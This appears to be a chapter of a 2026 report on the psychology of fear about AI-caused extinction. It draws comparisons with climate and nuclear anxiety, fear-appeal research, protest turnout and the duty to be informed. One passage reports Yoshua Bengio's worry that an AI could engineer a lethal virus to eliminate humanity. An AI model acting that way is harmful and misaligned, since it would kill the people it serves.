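The word "existential" adds to the confusion. Elaine Ryan, an Irish psychologist whose observations appear in Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, hears clients and readers ask where they fit now and what they can offer that AI can't. These questions are existential in the philosophical sense, because they concern the purpose of a life, but they assume that the person will be alive. Someone afraid of losing her job can retrain or look for other work, and within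 a few years she will know whether she was right. She can do much less about extinction, and she may never learn that the fear was unfounded, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't rule out one in the next.

A few questionnaires mention catastrophe. Jian Li and Jin-Song Huang (2020) included existential risk as one of eight dimensions of AI anxiety. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues (2021) tested a five-item scale of attitudes to AI, and one item reads, "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind." But a person can hold that belief calmly. To learn whether the belief harms people, researchers would have to pair such items with questions about sleep, work and mood, and ask the same people again later.

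Without such care, researchers can get startling figures. Jawaher Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) questioned 300 people in Saudi Arabia about existential anxiety over AI and reported that 96 percent feared death because of it and 93 percent felt threatened by meaninglessness. Serious distress in 96 percent of a population would be obvious without a survey, so the respondents were probably agreeing that the questions described something worrying.

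### What people write online

Forum posts are useful evidence because people write them unprompted. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify about 575,000 posts about harms from AI among 5.7 million written on Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026. It classified 82,024 of these, or 14 percent, as psychological distress. That category includes addiction to chatbots, grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, and crises involving self-harm. It also has a subcategory for anxiety and existential distress, which combines dread of extinction with fear of losing a career. Distress about catastrophe therefore accounts for at most 14 percent of the posts about harms, and probably far less.

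*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts, written between 2023 and 2025, from a forum about the dangers of AI and another for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Of the 1,185 posts sorted by theme, 146, about one in eight, concerned alignment, extinction or AI that acts on its own. A program that labels emotions scored posts about losing control higher for fear than posts about addiction, which scored higher for sadness and disgust.

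One younger user posted about anxiety that had grown as they took in expert commentary on extinction. They described panic about the future, fear for their family and a loss of meaning, and found it all exhausting. Zhu and colleagues also cite someone, possibly the same person, who was "genuinely terrified" after hearing experts discuss the risk and panicked about dying young.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that for some users, particularly younger ones, exposure to talk of AI risk is "sufficient to trigger panic". Their evidence can't support this. They know nothing about the user's earlier mental health, and the work they cite is about a different problem, teenagers' dependence on AI. They also acknowledge that they can't establish causes, say how common the distress is, or tell whether AI created it or added to troubles people already had. The post does show that such distress exists, and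 that at least one young person attributed it to what experts had told them.

### Climate anxiety

Caroline Hickman, a psychotherapist at the University of Bath, led the best-known survey of young people's distress about a global danger. In 2021 her team used an online panel to survey 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries: Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84 percent were at least moderately worried. Sadness, anxiety, anger, powerlessness, helplessness and guilt were each reported by more than half. Three-quarters found the future frightening, 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed, and 39 percent were hesitant to have children.

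More than 45 percent also said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. This figure comes nearest to measuring damage, but it counted trouble with any of eating, concentrating, working, studying, sleeping, enjoying oneself or relationships. A student who once stopped eating lunch because of a report on the Amazon could say yes, as could one who had stopped leaving the house. The share who said yes ranged from about a quarter in the United States to about three-quarters in India and the Philippines. Young Filipinos live with typhoons, which might explain part of the gap, but people in different countries also differ in how readily they agree with survey questions.

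Stricter questions give much lower figures. Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues (2022) asked 1,338 people in the UK about specific symptoms, such as whether thinking about climate change kept them from sleeping or concentrating. Fewer than 5 percent scored high enough to count as having climate anxiety, although far more were worried. Whitmarsh's respondents were adults of all ages and Hickman's were young, so the two results don't contradict each other, but age can hardly explain the whole difference. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2021) found in 25 countries that people with stronger negative feelings about climate change tended to report more insomnia. They surveyed each person only once, so bad sleepers may have felt worse about everything.

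Longer studies are rarer. Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando (2022) used data from a national study that followed 2,244 Australians from the age of 10 or 11 to 18 or 19. A minority worried a great deal about climate change at every age, and at the end of the study they had more symptoms of depression than those with moderate worry. Another group started out less worried and became more worried as they grew up, but they were not more depressed. This suggests that worrying about climate change is not enough by itself to make a teenager depressed. Perhaps only prolonged worry does harm, or perhaps the children who were already very worried at the start had a disposition that would have led to depression anyway. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it began after those children were already worried.

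### Nuclear fear in the 1980s

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than climate change is, because people feared that it would kill nearly everyone, and soon. Between 1978 and 1980 the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed more than a thousand American schoolchildren about it. Many wrote that they doubted they would grow up, or that planning for the future seemed pointless. Mack concluded that the threat of nuclear war was damaging children's development. But the children were not a random sample, and the questions may have prompted them to write about fears they would not have raised themselves.

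Large surveys confirmed that fear of nuclear war was common. In an annual study of American high-school seniors, the share who often worried about it rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to about 31 percent in 1982. By then roughly a third agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetimes. This is a more drastic belief than most Americans hold about AI in 2026. As far as anyone can tell, most of those who held it still went to college, looked for jobs and had children.

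Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist at Harvard who had spent years interviewing children from different backgrounds, doubted that the fear went deep. In 1985 he argued that the children who brought up nuclear war mostly had well-off parents who were active in the peace movement. Poor children had more immediate things to fear. His interviews were not a representative sample, but his point also applies to CNN's report, because a journalist looking for parents who are frightened of AI will find educated people who follow the news.

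The psychologist Susan Fiske (1987) reviewed the research and described the typical American adult as expecting nuclear war to be horrific and not expecting to survive it, but seldom worrying about it and doing nothing to prevent it. Michael Newcomb (1986) surveyed about 700 young adults in Los Angeles and found that those with more nuclear anxiety had less sense of purpose, were less satisfied with life, felt more powerless and depressed, and used more drugs. The threat of war may also have changed people's plans. The economist Joel Slemrod (1986) found that Americans saved a smaller share of their income in years when the threat seemed greater, though many other things changed in those years.

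The closest thing to a test of lasting harm is a Finnish study by Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004), which compared how often high-school students had feared nuclear war in the early 1990s with their mental health five years later. Those who had been afraid at least once a week had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression or an anxiety disorder. Poikolainen and colleagues treated frequent fear as a warning sign, which seems right, because a teenager who fears nuclear war every week deserves some attention whether the fear is a cause of later illness or an early symptom of it.

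### How AI differs

These two comparisons suggest that many people report intense fear of a global catastrophe in surveys, and that this fear disables a small but real minority of them. Worry about AI may be more harmful than these comparisons suggest in some ways and less in others.

Informed estimates of the existential risk from AI range from nearly zero to nearly certain, and this kind of uncertainty makes people more anxious. Climate scientists, by contrast, can tell a frightened student roughly how much warming to expect by 2050 and what would reduce it. Nuclear weapons were out of sight, but an office worker who fears AI may have to use it all day, and each improvement reminds her of where she thinks it is heading. She also hears warnings from the companies that make AI, whereas missile manufacturers did not warn that their missiles would probably be launched by accident. AI threatens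 her job as well, so one piece of news can add to both worries.

On the other hand, AI has not yet killed people on the scale of Hiroshima or a typhoon, so fewer people have memories that make the danger vivid. The loudest warnings were also only weeks old when journalists began asking about distress, whereas American pupils in 1982 had grown up with the bomb. Anyone whose fear began in September 2026 has had it for three months, and most fears set off by the news do not last. The response to *The Day After*, a television film that showed nuclear missiles destroying Kansas City, is also encouraging. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. Some psychologists had warned that viewers would be traumatised, but surveys of viewers found only modest effects.

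### People close to AI safety

People who work on AI safety, or have tried to, have lived with the fear longer than the public has. No published survey seems to compare their mental health with that of similar people in other fields, so the evidence below comes from what individuals have written or told reporters.

Worry about AI keeps some people awake. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and the most-cited researcher alive, told the journalist Stephen Witt in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping when he thought about the future, according to Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*. He worried that an AI would engineer a lethal virus to eliminate humanity. Few people are better placed than Bengio to do something about the risk, so being able to act does not guarantee that a person will worry less.

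People who worry about AI risk often describe feeling guilty. If more work might prevent extinction, taking an evening off can look like a betrayal. Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, began a long series of essays called "Replacing Guilt" in 2014 for readers who used guilt to drive themselves. Half of Hickman's respondents also felt guilty about climate change, but most of them had only their own consumption, such as flights and food, to feel guilty about. Someone who believes their career could affect whether humanity survives feels responsible for much more.

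Such a person may then be unable to get the career, because there are far more applicants than jobs in AI safety and in effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, which supplies many of the field's recruits. "After one year of applying for EA jobs" (2019) describes an anonymous writer's twenty unsuccessful applications to effective altruist organisations and the toll they took. The post drew a large response from readers who recognised the experience. Rejection hurts in any field, but an applicant who regards the work as the one thing that matters can conclude both that he isn't good enough and that he will have to watch the catastrophe from outside the field.

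Sustained worry about AI can isolate people. Family and old friends may find the subject absurd or morbid, so a person stops raising it with them and discusses it only with colleagues who share the fear and confirm it. Secrecy makes this isolation worse. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2021 that secrecy there and talk of how little time was left had contributed to a psychotic episode she had in 2017. Although the case had plenty of witnesses, others who knew the circumstances disputed how much the workplace had to do with it.

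Many also describe losing the sense that they have a future. People in their twenties write that they can't picture themselves at fifty, and a few have stopped saving for retirement. This isn't always a sign of distress, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent and stops saving may be acting sensibly on what she believes. It becomes a problem when she can't imagine any future at all and loses her reasons for finishing a degree, seeing a dentist or staying in touch with her sister, even though those reasons don't depend on reaching fifty.

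### Does the worry cause the harm?

If a survey finds that people who worry a lot about AI extinction are more depressed than people who don't, the worry may have caused the depression. But depressed and anxious people also expect bad outcomes more readily, and may look for a subject that matches their mood. Something else could also cause both, such as unemployment, which can lower a person's mood and leave them more time to read about AI. All three explanations are probably true of different people, and most of the evidence on AI, climate change and nuclear war can't distinguish between them.

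There is reasonable evidence that many people who worry about AI were already prone to anxiety. People who find uncertainty hard to bear worry more about nearly everything, and AI is an unusually large source of uncertainty. When Rowe and colleagues made a starting list of Reddit forums where people discuss harms from AI, they included forums for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 1983, someone with the same disposition would presumably have worried about missiles. If so, convincing that person that AI is safe would give only temporary relief.

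Sustained worry can still do harm. Worry at bedtime delays sleep, a run of short nights makes people more anxious the next day, and the anxiety gives them more to worry about. Vulnerable people are more likely to get caught in this loop.

The best evidence that exposure does harm comes from studies of news about violence. After the bombing of the Boston Marathon in 2013, Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults. People who had taken in six or more hours of coverage a day in the following week reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing. Stressed people may have watched more coverage, so Holman and Silver, with Rebecca Thompson (2019), followed more than 4,000 Americans for three years to test this. They found effects in both directions. People who had seen more coverage of Boston had more symptoms of trauma months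 later and worried more about future attacks. Those who worried more then watched more coverage of the 2016 shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, and were more distressed by it.

An experiment can rule out the explanation that anxious people choose to watch more bad news, because the experimenter chooses what they watch. Wendy Johnston and Graham Davey (1997) showed thirty people fourteen minutes of negative, neutral or positive television news. Those who saw the negative bulletin became sadder and more anxious, and afterwards they made more of a catastrophe out of personal worries unrelated to the news. The experiment was small and measured only the short-term effect. Nobody knows whether the effect would persist, or whether people get used to bad news if they see it every day.

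Unlike footage of a bombing, a warning about AI shows no injured people and makes an argument that a person might need to know. People become aware of the risk by reading such a warning once, and the studies give little reason to avoid that. They give more reason to be wary of the fortieth article, which rarely teaches the reader anything new and may be as much a symptom of anxiety as a cause of it. A separate question is whether distressed people are more likely to do something about the danger, which would affect how to weigh the harm of their distress.

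### Who is most at risk, and when to get help

Without direct evidence of who is most vulnerable to worry about AI, the best guide is who has suffered most from comparable fears. Young people report more distress about climate change than older people do, and they have more years of life to lose. People who have had an anxiety disorder, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder are at greater risk than others who read the same things. For those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, checking the latest forecasts can become a compulsion, with each reassurance wearing off faster than the last. People whose job or social life revolves around AI can't easily get away from the subject. Isolation probably raises the risk for everyone, as does losing a job, particularly to AI. New parents often already sleep badly and watch for threats to their child.

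Most people who are worried about AI need no treatment. Help is warranted when worry disrupts someone's sleep on most nights for more than a couple of weeks, or keeps them from working, studying, eating normally, or seeing friends. Panic attacks, drinking to get through the evening, and reading that a person wants to stop but can't are also reasons to see a doctor or therapist. People don't need to meet the criteria for a disorder before seeking help. Anyone who thinks about suicide should get help the same day, and in the United States people can call or text 988 at any hour. For a child, refusing school, new trouble with sleep, or repeated questions about whether the family is going to die are reasons to ask for advice.

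By this standard, the student who reads forecasts until three in the morning should get help now, although his 10 percent estimate may be right. A therapist could leave the estimate unchallenged and ask why he has stopped applying for jobs, since it implies a 90 percent chance that he will need one.

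## Whether fear leads to action or to avoidance

Fear of AI can lead a teacher to lobby for regulation, or a student to read forecasts until three in the morning and do nothing about them. Psychologists have studied this difference since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. The students who heard the most frightening lecture, with pictures of diseased gums, changed their habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists several defences against such messages that Janis and Feshbach described: people stop paying attention, turn against whoever is warning them, or forget the threat and play it down. Many later experiments found that fear did change people's behaviour, so a good theory had to explain both results.

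### Witte's model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed such a theory in 1992 and called it the extended parallel process model. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, she built on an earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. In her account, a person who receives a warning goes through these steps:

1. She judges the threat, which means asking how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
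2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes frightened and considers what she could do. She judges whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If she thinks it would work and that she could do it, she deals with the danger by following the recommendation.
4. If she doubts either, she is still frightened, and her own fear is the only thing she can change. She deals with it by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating her.

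The threat determines how strongly a person reacts, and efficacy, the belief that they can do something about it, determines whether they act or avoid it. A more frightening message should therefore help when people have that belief and lead to avoidance when they don't.

Suppose a nurse reads a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years and that the companies building it don't know how to control it. The threat is extreme and includes her, but the warning doesn't include anything she could do about it, so she can only change how she feels. She might decide that the researcher wants attention, or mute the word "AI" on her phone.

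A second message repeats the warning and adds that a Senate committee will vote on an AI safety bill next Thursday, that her senator is undecided, and that his office counts calls. It includes the phone number and a two-sentence script. If she believes that calls matter and that she can manage one, she calls during her lunch break. If she thinks senators listen only to donors, the second message will work no better on her than the first, even though it names an action.

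Hubinger's September post resembled the first message because it gave readers nothing to do about the danger. He was speaking candidly rather than campaigning, but if Witte is right, this kind of warning is the most likely to make people avoid the subject.

The model is easy to misuse, because avoidance and disagreement can look the same from outside. About a quarter of Americans told *Politico*'s pollsters that the warnings were marketing. Some of them may have been protecting themselves from fear, while others may have reasoned that AI companies profit when their products seem powerful. Someone who treats every sceptic as being in denial will never find evidence against the model, or against their own view of AI. The student is also hard to explain. He sees a huge threat and nothing he can do about it, so the model predicts that he will avoid the subject, yet he reads about it all night.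 Reading may be his way of managing fear, but if constant reading counts as managing fear just as avoidance does, the model predicts very little.

### What experiments with frightening messages found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations further towards what the message recommended. This is a modest effect, meaning that a random person who got the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58 percent of the time.

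Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they did not. This supports Witte's claim that efficacy makes fear more productive. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, which counts against the prediction that fear without efficacy leads to avoidance.

It doesn't refute that prediction, because a message can omit efficacy without making people feel helpless. Smokers already know that quitting would protect their lungs, but few people know what would protect them from AI. Experiments that vary efficacy directly are a better test. In the 1960s Godwin Chu warned Taiwanese schoolchildren about roundworm and varied how effective he said a drug against it was. Frightening them had an effect on behaviour of 0.36 when he described the drug as weak, 0.52 when moderately effective,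 and 1.71 when highly effective. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) looked only at experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and concluded that threats worked only when efficacy was high. They had few experiments to analyse, and researchers still disagree about whether frightening people is a good idea, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes.

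There are other reasons for caution. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people were, so the analysis is much better evidence about the effects of frightening messages than about the effects of fear itself. In about four-fifths of the samples, people answered on the day they saw the message. More than half of the samples were university students, and in the 45 samples from the general population the average effect was only 0.14, though the difference from students may be due to chance. Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

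Tannenbaum found that very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, so describing extinction in more detail probably wouldn't make a warning about AI more effective. Frightening messages also had about twice the effect when they recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, as when they recommended something people had to keep doing. This suggests that asking people to make one phone call would work better than asking them to campaign for life. But most of these experiments were about health, where people can usually protect themselves by their own behaviour, whereas individuals can't protect themselves from human extinction that way.

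### Does climate anxiety produce activists?

Climate change is a better comparison in this respect, because no one can stop it alone. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries, mostly students. In 24 of the countries, people who were more anxious about the climate did more in private, such as saving energy. They were more likely to take part in activism in only 12 countries, and they had worse mental well-being in 31.

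The United States may be one of the places where climate anxiety goes with activism. Matthew Ballew and colleagues (2024) found that Americans who were distressed about climate change were more likely to take collective action, such as contacting officials. Anger may matter more than anxiety, however. In Norway, Thea Gregersen and colleagues (2023) found that anger predicted activism better than the other emotions they studied. Samantha Stanley and colleagues (2021) likewise found that angrier Australians did more for the climate, in public and in private, and had better mental health. Anger usually has a target, such as a government or an oil company, so an angry person has an idea of whom to pressure.

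These surveys can't show that emotion causes activism, because activists spend time with people who talk about the climate, which could make them more anxious or angry. An experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) with 59,440 people in 63 countries avoids this problem. They tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action, including a gloomy message designed to arouse negative emotions. This message increased people's sharing of climate information on social media more than any other method. But when participants could have a real tree planted by working through a dull task on a screen, none of the eleven methods got them to do more of the task, and several led them to do less.

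Fear seems able to get people to do things that are easy and close at hand, but there is much less evidence that it gets them to do anything demanding. There are also fewer things a person can do privately about AI than about climate change. Someone worried about the climate can cycle to work, insulate the loft and eat less beef. The nearest equivalent for AI is to stop using it, but SmarterArticles suggests that many people who read the September warnings went on to ask a chatbot to draft an email, perhaps within the hour.

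### Numbing

Some people may fail to act because they feel too little. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb in 1962. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything about the dead and dying, although they could see clearly what had happened. Lifton called this psychic numbing and thought it had protected them from being overwhelmed. He later argued that a milder numbness had spread to everyone who lived with nuclear weapons.

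The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks large numbers can numb even people who have not experienced a trauma. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people five dollars and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found no difference, so the effect may be small or depend on the circumstances.

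Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) found that people felt less good about helping a child, and were less willing to do it, when reminded of other children they couldn't help. Someone who could lower the risk from AI by a tiny amount might be similarly discouraged by how much of the risk would remain.

Numbing and avoidance call for opposite remedies. People who avoid the subject because they are too frightened, as Witte describes, need something they can do about the risk. A vivid story might help more with people who are numb because extinction is only a number to them, as Slovic describes. The poll respondents who thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher could be in either group.

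### How many people marched

On 28 February 2026, two campaign groups led a march past the London offices of several AI companies. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants to pause development of the most advanced AI, while Pull the Plug, a newer British group, wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop it. PauseAI (2026) reported a turnout of more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 at the peak and gives Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile account of what appears to be the same event, Evans (2026) counted 100 at the opening rally.

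Attendance is less certain for PauseAI's London rally on 21 November, which the group called its largest yet. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) and *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, both report around 1,000 people. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says only that there were hundreds. None gives a police count, so it is safer to treat 1,000 as the upper end. Hundreds more marched on 5 December with Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

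American protests were no bigger. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds of people marched between AI companies' offices in San Francisco in July. But *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that only about two dozen joined a protest there on 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned. *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (KQED, 2026) reports that about two dozen also gathered outside OpenAI's office on 20 October, during a walkout across 50 cities and campuses.

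Many of these people came for reasons other than extinction. Marchers in February often told Transformer's reporter about data centres and water, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies were using their work. Marching is only one way to act, though. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days of the September warnings. Its first protest, in 2023, had two people. SmarterArticles is therefore wrong to write that "nothing happened" after the warnings.

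Far more people agree with a movement than turn up for it. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) surveyed a Dutch community around the time of a huge 1983 demonstration in The Hague against nuclear missiles. About 74 percent sympathised with the peace movement's aims, 10 percent intended to go, and 4 percent went. The 74 percent is close to Quinnipiac's figure for Americans concerned about AI and human survival, but far fewer people have turned out to protest about AI. A 4 percent turnout among London's nine million people would be 360,000.

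### Why so few people act

Shallow belief probably explains much of the gap. Someone who has never thought about extinction can tell a pollster that it is "somewhat likely" and soon forget the question. Answers vary widely when pollsters change the wording, which suggests that many people have no settled opinion. But shallow belief can't explain why people who joined PauseAI in September stayed at home in November. If at least 20,000 signed up, the November crowd was at most 5 percent of them. This is about the same proportion as among sympathisers in the Dutch survey, though many of those who signed up will have lived far from London.

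Low efficacy is a better explanation for these people. They may have wanted a pause but doubted that walking to Downing Street would help bring one about. The Dutch marchers were opposing a specific plan to station missiles in their country, whereas AI campaigners were asking for an international agreement that would have to include China. People stay at home because they doubt that protest changes policy, whether or not they are right, which a later section considers.

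A free rider, by contrast, thinks a march could succeed but leaves it to others because she will benefit whether or not she goes. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) found signs of this among students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march in 2016. Students who were told that more of their classmates planned to attend than they had thought became less likely to go. If they had been staying away because they thought a small march was hopeless, the news should have made them more likely to go.

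Trusting others to handle the risk differs from free-riding because it needn't be selfish. In September 2026 a person could read that the heads of the leading AI companies favoured slowing down and that members of Congress had proposed a ban, and conclude that competent people had the risk under control. AI is also a very complicated problem, and Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay (2012) found that people who felt ignorant about a complicated problem tended to trust the government more to deal with it and to avoid learning about it.

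Distrust can discourage people from acting or move them to act. People who think the warnings are marketing have no reason to march, and those who think politicians are corrupt may see no point in marching. But distrust of technology companies was one of the few things the February marchers shared, and they roared "no" when a speaker asked whether they trusted the companies with their jobs, data and children.

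The most ordinary explanation is that people have competing needs. A march takes most of a Saturday, and people have shifts, children and sick parents. This explains why a particular person stays at home better than it explains why AI marches are so small, since the people who join large marches for other causes are busy too.

Perhaps the most neglected explanation for why worried people don't act is that nobody asked them to. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organiser writes that despite all the leafleting, virtually everyone who came knew someone else who was going. Doug McAdam (1986) found something similar among students who had applied to do the dangerous work of registering black voters in Mississippi in the summer of 1964. The students who went had much the same beliefs as those who withdrew, but they knew more of the other volunteers.

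These explanations can each be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Researchers could still learn which matters most, because each leads to different predictions.

| Main reason people don't act | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Shallow belief | Many people change their answer when asked again a month later, and those who call extinction likely plan for retirement like everyone else |
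| Low efficacy | Offering a specific action, with evidence that it works, gets people to act, especially the most frightened |
| Free-riding | People become less likely to come when they hear that turnout will be high |
| Trust in others | People act more after news that companies or governments have broken their promises |
| Distrust of the warnings | The same warning has more effect when it comes from someone with nothing to sell |
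| Competing needs | Childcare, free travel or a march close to home raises turnout |
| Nobody asked | An invitation from a friend raises turnout, even though it changes nobody's beliefs |

Researchers would need to record what people do, because people overstate their good deeds in surveys. Most of these tests would be cheap, and a campaign group could run several by sending different invitations to randomly chosen parts of its mailing list.

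### Does acting relieve the anxiety?

Activists often tell anxious people that taking action will make them feel better. This might work, because a person who joins a group meets others who don't find her fear absurd, spends less time alone with the news, and may come to feel less helpless. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 young American adults and found that climate anxiety was less strongly associated with symptoms of depression among those who took part in collective action. The association was no weaker among those who took private action, such as recycling.

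But people who are already coping may be more likely to act, since someone too depressed to answer messages won't organise a petition. Activists could therefore look healthier than equally worried bystanders even if activism did nothing for them. If instead the most frightened people are the ones who join, activists will look worse than everyone else even if joining helped them. Surveys that question each person only once can't distinguish between these possibilities.

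Experiments on whether taking action improves well-being have had mixed results. Malte Klar and Tim Kasser (2009) had some students write to their cafeteria's manager about ethical matters, such as fairly traded food, and others write about the food's taste and convenience. The first group felt more alive and energetic afterwards, but the task took only minutes and nobody tracked the students for long. Ashley Whillans and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned students to regular volunteering, but this did not improve their well-being. Neither experiment involved people who were afraid of a catastrophe.

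Taking action doesn't always calm people. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. She has put her degree on hold, volunteers for PauseAI, and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. She still cries about it a few times a week. We can't tell from her story whether she would be worse off if she did nothing, or better off if she thought about AI less.

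In September 2026, when PauseAI's British branch had tens of thousands of new supporters, it could have tested whether activism relieves fear of AI. It could have chosen at random whom to train first, then compared their sleep and mood three months later with those of supporters still waiting. It would also have been useful to ask some of the anxious supporters to volunteer at a food bank instead. Volunteering might help too, since therapists treat depression partly by getting people to schedule activities they value. If an evening at the food bank relieved fear of AI as well as an evening of lobbying did, the relief would come from company and purpose and have little to do with AI.

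Until someone runs such a trial, the advice is worth trying on a small scale. An anxious person who has done nothing could write one letter or go to one meeting and see how she feels afterwards. The risk is that she will choose whatever calms her over whatever might help. The teacher has already done a good deal and still sleeps badly after seven months, so another evening of lobbying probably isn't what she needs.

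## What an ordinary person should know, and whom to believe

The bus driver's brother has heard that some people who work in AI are worried, but he has never looked into why. He could learn the basic arguments in an evening. It is less clear whether he should, because there is a reasonable argument that an ordinary citizen has no reason to study a question like this.

### Is there a duty to find out?

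The economist Anthony Downs made that argument about politics in general in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Studying the candidates takes a voter time, and it benefits her only if her vote changes who wins. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate's victory were worth $10,000 to her, finding out which candidate was better would bring her an expected gain of about a sixtieth of a cent. Downs concluded that it is rational for most voters to stay ignorant, even though everyone would be better off if everyone were informed.

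AI risk fits Downs's argument well. A person can't protect herself from extinction by reading about it, as she can from a bad mortgage by reading the contract. What she learns matters mainly through what she asks of governments and companies. But Downs counted only the voter's own gain, and someone who cares what happens to other people has far more at stake. The knowledge also matters directly to a few people's choices, such as whether an engineer accepts a job at an AI company.

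The philosopher Jason Brennan agrees that citizens may stay ignorant, but thinks they shouldn't vote if they do. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) he argues that nobody has a duty to vote, since people can serve the common good in other ways, but that those who do vote must have good reason to think their choice serves it. He compares bad votes to pollution. Each does almost no harm, but people shouldn't join in a harmful collective activity when they can easily stay out. On this view the brother does nothing wrong by knowing nothing about AI, provided he doesn't choose a candidate because of her AI policy. It's less clear what Brennan's view implies for a voter who understands healthcare and taxes but not AI, because she can't vote on two issues and abstain on the third.

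But ignorance isn't always an excuse. The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) described a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal, and most people blame him. The case for blaming the brother is weaker, because he has no patient and no journal contains the answer. Still, he has had a clear sign that something might be wrong, and finding out more would take him an evening. If there is anything useful he could do about AI, he can't excuse himself by saying that he never looked. That supports a duty to look into the matter properly once, but gives no reason to follow it every day. Someone who avoids the subject because she suspects that learning about it would oblige her to act has a worse excuse than he does.

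### Choosing between experts

If the brother does look, he will find that Yoshua Bengio is frightened and Yann LeCun is not, although they shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. He can't check their arguments himself. Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) suggests that a layperson in this position look at how each side answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, and each side's credentials, interests and track record.

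Counting experts helps only if they formed their views independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Counting AI experts raises a milder version of this problem. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to go into AI safety, and people who don't are more likely to build AI, so the majority view in either group partly reflects who joined it.

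It isn't clear who the experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked them about the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One wrote that the biggest risk is people ruling catastrophe out as impossible, while another objected that current methods don't lead to general AI. Only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, and the least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or it may be that only worried people bother to learn them. Either way, someone can be excellent at building AI without having thought much about how it might go wrong.

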